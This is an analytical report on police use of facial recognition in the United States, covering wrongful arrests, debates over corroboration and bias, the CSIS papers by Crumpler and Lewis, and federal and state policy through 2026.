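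In August 2024, Florida police arrested Robert Dillon for allegedly trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. They had run a facial recognition search on grainy surveillance photos, and a restaurant employee then picked Dillon's photo from a lineup, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. If the employee had seen the suspect in person, he or she had a better basis for an identification than the contractor in Detroit, but a lineup built around a lookalike is difficult for any witness.

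Dillon is suing, and the ACLU represents him. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* alleges that police left important facts out of their warrant application. The suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant, while Dillon lived five hours away and had told police that he had never been to the city. A search of license plate records had not found his car near the restaurant. If the allegations are true, investigators applied for the warrant despite having good reasons to doubt the match.

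Dillon was one of 15 people known to have suffered such an arrest in the United States, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), published on June 10. The later CSIS paper reported three known cases, and the Federation of American Scientists gave a count of "at least nine" for March 2026. In September, Payne's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) reported that Jacksonville officers had wrongly arrested a 38-year-old man, whom the ACLU's total may not include. All these totals are minimums, because police often do not tell defendants that they used a face search.

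The frequency of such mistakes is harder to establish. The CSIS paper compares its three cases with roughly 10 million arrests a year, but most of those arrests probably had nothing to do with facial recognition. A fair comparison would use only arrests that began with a face search, and nobody has a national figure for those. New York police alone made 2,878 such arrests in their first five years of using the technology, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The known cases show that human review does not reliably catch false matches, but they do not provide an error rate.

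### Training and corroboration

The CSIS paper argues that people were largely at fault in these cases. Witnesses and investigators confirmed the wrong matches, and thousands of false arrests happen without any facial recognition. It argues that trained analysts would have rejected the image in the Williams case and that trained investigators would have looked for more evidence. Higher standards could therefore remove "much of the risk". Detroit has since changed its policy, and it settled over the arrest in 2024, according to the ACLU of Maryland.

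The FBI already has rules of this kind for its mugshot system. Users must complete training that meets guidelines on image quality and cognitive bias, and they may not arrest someone based solely on a search result. The bureau told Congress that nine audits up to May 2019 had found no violations. However, the FBI was auditing its own system, and the audits do not show how police departments use other software.

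Wessler (2024), an ACLU lawyer, rejects the reply in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, arguing that the extra steps police take after a match can make the original error worse. The arrests of Williams and Dillon support this argument, since in both cases police took another step and it wrongly confirmed the match. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, puts more of the blame on how police used the results. He says they treated candidates as probable cause for an arrest when they should have treated them as leads to investigate independently.

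These positions differ less than they seem to, because much depends on what counts as corroboration. A rule requiring only some further evidence would have allowed Dillon's arrest, since police had the lineup. A stricter rule would require evidence that does not depend on the suspect's appearance. In a bank robbery case that Finklea and colleagues describe, an FBI agent followed up a possible match by interviewing the suspect's associates, who identified him in the bank's footage. Associates are better placed than strangers to recognize a suspect, but they were still judging his appearance. The license plate search in Dillon's case was a more independent check, and it gave police no reason to think he had been there.

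## The case for forward-looking rules and its use in US debates

Corroboration and human review protect people from wrong matches. Crumpler wanted lawmakers to prepare as well for systems that seldom produce them. His argument in the CSIS essay has five steps:

1. Accuracy is rising fast.
2. Misidentification will therefore become a smaller risk.
3. Better systems will attract more users, including people who would abuse them.
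4. The main danger will increasingly come from systems that work, because unrestricted use in public places would allow unprecedented collection of data about people's movements and behavior.
5. Lawmakers should therefore write rules for the technology's future, not for its present state.

Crumpler names economic exploitation, political manipulation and discrimination as possible results. He also expects benefits for security and accessibility, and wants rules that preserve them.

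### How well the premises hold

NIST's results support the first premise, but the second needs more evidence than Crumpler gives. His leading figure measures misses, whereas misidentification means picking the wrong person. The two are linked because a better algorithm lets an operator raise the threshold and cut false positives without missing more people, but the operator has to choose to do so. A police department that always asks for a full candidate list will get wrong candidates no matter how good the algorithm is.

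The second and third premises also imply opposite changes in the number of people misidentified. If the share of searches ending in a mistaken identification fell to a tenth of its old level while police ran twenty times as many searches, that number would double.

The fourth premise is the strongest because it holds whether or not errors become rare. Some lawmakers overlooked it. California's 2019 ban on facial recognition in police body cameras was meant partly to stop the cameras from becoming what Assemblyman Phil Ting called "a 24-hour surveillance tool". *A Californian Algorithm*, a law review article by Davies (2021), reports that the legislature set the ban to expire on January 1, 2023, in the hope that developers would fix the technology's flaws by then. But more accurate software makes a camera better at tracking people, so accuracy gains are a poor reason to let a ban meant to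 prevent surveillance lapse.

The fifth step is the least developed. Crumpler does not say whether police should need a warrant to use facial recognition to track someone through a city, how long anyone may keep the data, or which uses the law should forbid.

### The objection from present harm

Critics reply that mistakes are already harming people. Laurin (2021), a law professor, told a House hearing that courts do not admit facial recognition matches as proof of identity, but that federal investigations built on them still lead to arrests, convictions and prison. She added that the criminal justice system is poorly designed to catch the errors. POGO told a presidential commission on law enforcement that a lead from an unreliable match was like one from a contaminated DNA sample, and that it would be little comfort that such evidence was "just used for leads". An investigation can also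 traumatize an innocent person who is never charged.

A New Jersey case shows one possible remedy for present errors. Detectives investigating Francisco Arteaga found no match in a state database and then asked New York police, whose system returned 200 or more possible matches per search. Frascella, Wiener and colleagues supported Arteaga in *Brief of Amici Curiae*, written for three civil liberties and defense lawyers' groups. They argued that an early error influences every later step, so the defense needs details of the search. An appeals court agreed in 2023 that such information was vital for challenging the identification, according to *Transparency and Policy Recommendations for Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2024), a submission by the Center for Democracy & Technology.

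Crumpler concedes much of this objection. He writes that protection against misidentification "will always be important" because the technology will never be perfect. He adds that it matters especially now because many vendors' systems are still inaccurate. The remaining disagreement is about priorities. His advice not to fixate on the technology's current state could encourage a legislature to postpone rules that would help immediately, such as disclosure to defendants. He also wrote before the harm from misidentification was as visible. News of Robert Williams's arrest, widely considered the first known US case, broke ten weeks after the essay appeared.

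### Whether bias will fade

In his companion essay, Crumpler applies the same reasoning to bias. He relies mainly on NIST's 2019 study, which found demographic differences in most algorithms. False positive rates could differ between groups by a factor of ten or even a hundred, while miss rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. False positive rates were generally higher for Asian, African American and American Indian people than for white people, for women than for men, and for children and the elderly than for middle-aged adults.

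Crumpler found two reasons for optimism. The first is that differences between demographic groups were much smaller in algorithms that were more accurate overall. This compares algorithms at one time, so it makes a decline in bias plausible without showing one, and a buyer benefits only by choosing one of the better algorithms. The second is that some algorithms showed "no discernible bias whatsoever", which is stronger than NIST's own wording. *Addressing Legitimate Concerns About Government Use of Facial Recognition Technologies* (Finch, 2020), a Heritage Foundation paper, quotes NIST as finding that some one-to-many algorithms had "similar" false positive rates across the groups it compared.

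Crumpler identifies training data as the most important factor. An algorithm trained on few examples of a group will recognize members of that group less well, which may explain why Chinese algorithms did better than many American ones on Asian faces. He proposes that governments buy only from vendors that have passed an audit covering their training data, at least for high-risk uses such as policing. A regulator or accredited assessors could carry out the audits, and NIST could oversee representative public datasets for developers to use.

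Finch would instead set maximum false positive rates for each demographic group in systems the federal government buys. That approach measures the outcome directly and doesn't require developers to open their data, which Crumpler expects them to resist. An audit could better show why an algorithm fails. Either check could miss problems that appear only in use, so CDT wants tests under conditions close to real police work, at every threshold an agency plans to use.

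Later evidence does not show that bias has faded across the market. The Congressional Research Service describes two studies sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security. The first, from 2023, covered 158 systems and found higher similarity scores for lighter-skinned participants in 99% of its models. This result does not give an error rate, because a difference in scores causes an error only if it moves a comparison across the match threshold. The second, from 2025, found that in certain realistic tests some current systems detected the faces of 99.7% of lighter-skinned people but only about 76% of darker-skinned people, who therefore went undetected roughly 80 times as often.

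The 2025 result concerns face detection, which happens before any comparison. If the software cannot find a person's face, that person may be unable to use a gate or log in, but the software has not mistaken them for someone else. The systems also relied on older, nonproprietary detection methods. The study therefore doesn't refute Crumpler's claim about the best algorithms, but it does show that improvements in NIST's top-ranked algorithms can fail to reach products in use.

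Crumpler recognizes one kind of bias that better software cannot remove. African American men are over-represented in the mugshot databases that many police departments search, so even an algorithm that was equally accurate for every group would identify and track them more often, and they would also face more false matches.

Changing the gallery may not solve the problem. According to EPIC (2024), a submission by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Detroit police can search a database that includes driver's license photos and covers almost every Michigan resident. But the submission says the city's linked cameras are concentrated in majority-Black areas. EPIC also cites a study of more than 1,000 US cities that found police use of facial recognition contributed to greater racial disparity in arrests.

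### The 2021 CSIS papers

Crumpler developed the argument in two papers with James Andrew Lewis, who directed the center's technology program. *Questions about Facial Recognition*, the 2021 CSIS paper discussed earlier for its account of wrongful arrests, said the evidence suggested that the problem of bias "will disappear". This was a stronger forecast than in the companion essay, which had said that improvements would "slowly eliminate" existing biases. Crumpler and Lewis cited a DHS assessment of 11 commercial systems in which the most accurate showed almost no demographic effect.

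The paper also made proposals that the 2020 essay lacked. Lewis and Crumpler called for a national privacy law, human review, substantial corroboration before police act on a match, and disclosure to defendants. Most of these measures address present errors as well as future surveillance.

The 2020 essay had presented surveillance as the growing danger, but the 2021 paper called fears of a slide toward a Chinese-style surveillance state "unsupported by evidence" and pointed to US law and institutions as safeguards. It also said that US police had used facial recognition at protests only to identify people suspected of crimes. But a June 2021 *Sun Sentinel* investigation, which CDT cites, found that at least three Florida agencies had submitted more than a dozen images that referred to protests or protesters but to no crime.

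The second paper, *Responsible Use Principles and the Legislative Landscape*, followed in September 2021. It sets out principles under nine headings, including permissible use, transparency, data retention, redress and training data. Several go well beyond the 2020 essay:

- Agencies should update their algorithms frequently, and Congress could set minimum accuracy levels for sensitive uses.
- The law should stop agencies from reusing images for a new purpose without consent or transparency.
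- Some uses may require a warrant, and travelers should be able to opt out at airports without penalty.
- Agencies should publish annual reports on their use of the technology.

Lewis and Crumpler oppose bans and prefer one national framework to differing state and city rules. They conclude that the risks are "small" once people stop confusing facial recognition with facial characterization, which estimates traits such as age or gender from a single face. This distinction matters for interpreting a well-known 2018 study that found error rates of almost 35% for dark-skinned women, because the study tested gender classification, not identification. But NIST's 2019 findings concerned recognition, so the distinction is no reason to discount them.

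DHS helped fund both papers, and NEC's American arm helped fund the second. DHS uses facial recognition and NEC sells it, so both had an interest in its continued use. That interest is relevant when weighing the claim that the risks are small, though it does not make the arguments wrong.

### Who cited the 2020 essay

The only confirmed citation of the essay in a US legal or policy text is in Davies's article in the *Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law*, which gives the essay's date as April 14, 2020. Davies uses the essay to define verification and identification and to explain why verification is usually more accurate. He does not use its argument about future surveillance or address most privacy questions.

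California's Assembly Bill 2261, which failed in 2020, would have restricted police use of facial recognition for "ongoing surveillance", the kind of danger Crumpler stressed. Davies objects that the bill neglected searches for suspects after a crime. His own proposal focuses on present errors. It would require at least two independent examiners to approve the quality of each probe photo before a search, with a third to settle disagreements. Like Crumpler, Davies points to the technology's rapid improvement, which he uses to argue against an indefinite ban, but he cites NIST for the evidence.

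Other texts make related arguments without a traceable link to the essay:

| Text | Related argument | Reference to Crumpler |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | The technology is dangerous when it works poorly and when it works well | None |
| EPIC | Perfect accuracy would not remove the danger and might increase it | None |
| Frascella and colleagues | Later investigative steps do not automatically cure a false match | None in the table of authorities |
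| POGO | Police need limits on both errors and surveillance | Not named in the testimony's text |
| Finch | Standards are better than a ban | Not named in the paper's text |
| Congressional Research Service | Facial recognition differs from facial characterization | Cites a June 2021 CSIS explainer instead |

The many law reviews, hearing records and bill analyses on the subject may contain other citations. But a single citation for definitions is not evidence that the essay's policy argument influenced lawmakers. Neither is similar wording, because advocates could reach the same view from NIST's reports and long-standing concerns about surveillance.

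CDT and EPIC make similar arguments but favor different policies. CDT would let police search for a person only with probable cause and only for serious crimes, and would prohibit scanning crowds. EPIC wants to ban federal law enforcement from using facial recognition. It doubts that rules would be enough, because agencies have repeatedly failed to complete privacy assessments that the law already requires. Crumpler's premise that working systems are dangerous does not settle this dispute, which is about whether agencies would obey the rules.

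### US policy in 2026

By May 2026, Congress had still not passed a general law on facial recognition. The Congressional Research Service counted at least 18 states that had considered bills on police use within about five years. Colorado and Washington require a warrant or court order for certain uses, such as continuous surveillance and real-time identification. These laws come closest to the forward-looking rules Crumpler wanted. Oregon and New Hampshire ban facial recognition with police body cameras, and Maine and Montana require probable cause for most police searches that use it, according to CDT.

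Bills in Congress address both facial recognition's current errors and its wider use. The Facial Recognition Act of 2025 would require annual NIST tests of police systems for accuracy and bias. Another bill would restrict the technology in some federally assisted housing. In early 2026, members of Congress proposed limits on mobile biometric surveillance by DHS and a ban on the use of facial recognition by Immigration and Customs Enforcement and Customs and Border Protection.

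Federal use has grown, as Crumpler predicted. A DHS rule that took effect in December 2025 extended facial recognition to all noncitizens entering or leaving the country through airports, seaports and land crossings. The government may keep some noncitizens' photos for up to 75 years.

ICE agents also use a smartphone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and search for their identities. The app sends each photo to the matching service that Customs and Border Protection uses for travelers. In 2021, Lewis and Crumpler called the agency's use of facial recognition at entry points a success story, but urged rules against reusing images for new purposes. EPIC warned in 2024 that the government would be tempted to extend systems built to verify identity to surveillance.

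Mobile Fortify supports the forecast of wider use. The Congressional Research Service attributes the technology's spread largely to technical advances and commercial products. The app is weaker evidence for the forecast about tracking, because an agent points a phone at a particular person rather than following everyone through a network of cameras. It still creates lasting records. ICE keeps each photo for 15 years, including photos of citizens, and does not have to let people opt out.

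The older concern about mistakes has persisted as facial recognition has become more widely used. The Congressional Research Service notes that a scan may contribute to someone's detention if it misidentifies them or they refuse to cooperate. In a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in January 2026, a US citizen alleges that ICE detained him after agents repeatedly tried to scan his face.
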